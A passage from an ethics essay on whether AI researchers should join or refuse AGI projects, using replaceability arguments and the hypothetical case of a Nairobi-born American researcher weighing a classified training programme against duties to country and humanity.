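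The objection is hard to reconcile with the colleague's earlier claim that very few people can do her job. If he was right, the project can't easily replace her, and her refusal matters. If a replacement is ready, she lets nobody down by moving to the drug start-up.

Even when each person is replaceable, a group may not be. Say a project invites 300 people and needs 250, so the first 50 refusals change nothing and the 51st stops it. Suppose a researcher has a one in a hundred chance of being the 51st to refuse, and the project would add 1 percentage point to the risk that everyone dies. The expected loss is 82 million lives, as in the earlier example, so her refusal saves 820,000 on average. These figures are invented, and if the project would instead lower the risk by the same amount, the case against refusing would be equally strong. But the example shows why "it will happen anyway" doesn't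 settle the matter for any one person.

She should compare the difference she would make in each job. If she tests models for dangerous behaviour and her replacement would be less careful, the objection gives her a good reason to stay. If she makes training runs more efficient and her replacement would be just as good, leaving does little harm or good, and she can spend her time on work that few others would do. Hardly anyone works on verifying agreements, so she would add much more there. If somebody later replaced her in that work, she would have no reason to mind.

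Some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them anyway. It is wrong to drive the getaway car for a robbery, for example, even if the gang has another driver waiting. But that case is clear only because everyone knows what the gang is doing. Honest researchers can disagree about whether an AGI project is more like the robbery or more like an ambulance run, and one who believes it is like an ambulance run after examining the evidence carefully does nothing wrong by joining it.

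### A researcher from Nairobi

Grace grew up in Nairobi, where her mother and two brothers still live. She studied in the United States, works for an American AI company and became an American citizen in 2023. She is invited to join a classified programme that will train a model well beyond anything the public has seen, to stay ahead of China. The engineer from Hyderabad would probably never get this invitation, because security clearances normally go only to citizens. Officials will vet Grace's relatives, restrict her travel and bind her to secrecy for life. They tell her that the risk of losing control of the model is low, but she can't see the safety tests until she has signed.

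If the stakes for humanity cancel her duty to the country, as in the case of the bank robber, her citizenship gives her no reason to accept. She should ask only what her joining would do for people everywhere. Her Kenyan origins don't count either, since a view that gives Americans no priority can give Kenyans none, though she can still care more about her own mother. She can't tell from what officials have told her whether the programme makes the world safer, so she should decline and work on something like verification, and she owes nobody an apology for that. If she had good evidence that an American lead would protect everyone, then on the same view she should join, and so should a Kenyan citizen with the same skills.

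If the stakes only outweigh the duty, as with the injured cyclist, she has to weigh the two against each other. She owes Americans something, and if ties of nationality count, she may owe Kenyans something too. In the earlier example, a race that protected only Americans was worth running only if each American counted for almost six foreigners. Few people in her position would accept that, so she should probably decline. But she would then have to make up for it, perhaps by helping American hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that AI can now find in their software. If she came to believe that the race would spare most of the world from domination, she should join.

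If the stakes limit the duty to serve without cancelling it, a recruit has a reason to join the programme, but she should set conditions. Somebody outside its chain of command must be able to stop a training run. She must see at least a summary of the safety tests before she signs. The programme must not do to people in Nairobi what it would be wrong to do to people in Ohio. She must also be free to take her objections to an inspector general and to the intelligence committees of Congress, which American law allows for some complaints about secret work. If officials agree, she should join, and leave if they break their word. If they won't discuss the tests, she can't tell what limits the stakes place on her duty, and she should decline.

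Then her manager tells her that another candidate will accept the role tomorrow if she declines. This matters on the first two views, because she is deciding partly by results, and she may do more good inside if the other candidate is reckless. It matters much less on the third view, because she may not break a rule just because someone else would.

Two of the three views imply that Grace should decline the offer, given what she now knows, and the third implies that she should bargain first. Since the limiting version of the objection has the best support, she should start by asking for the conditions before she signs. After she signs, secrecy may prevent her from telling the next recruit if the programme breaks one of them.
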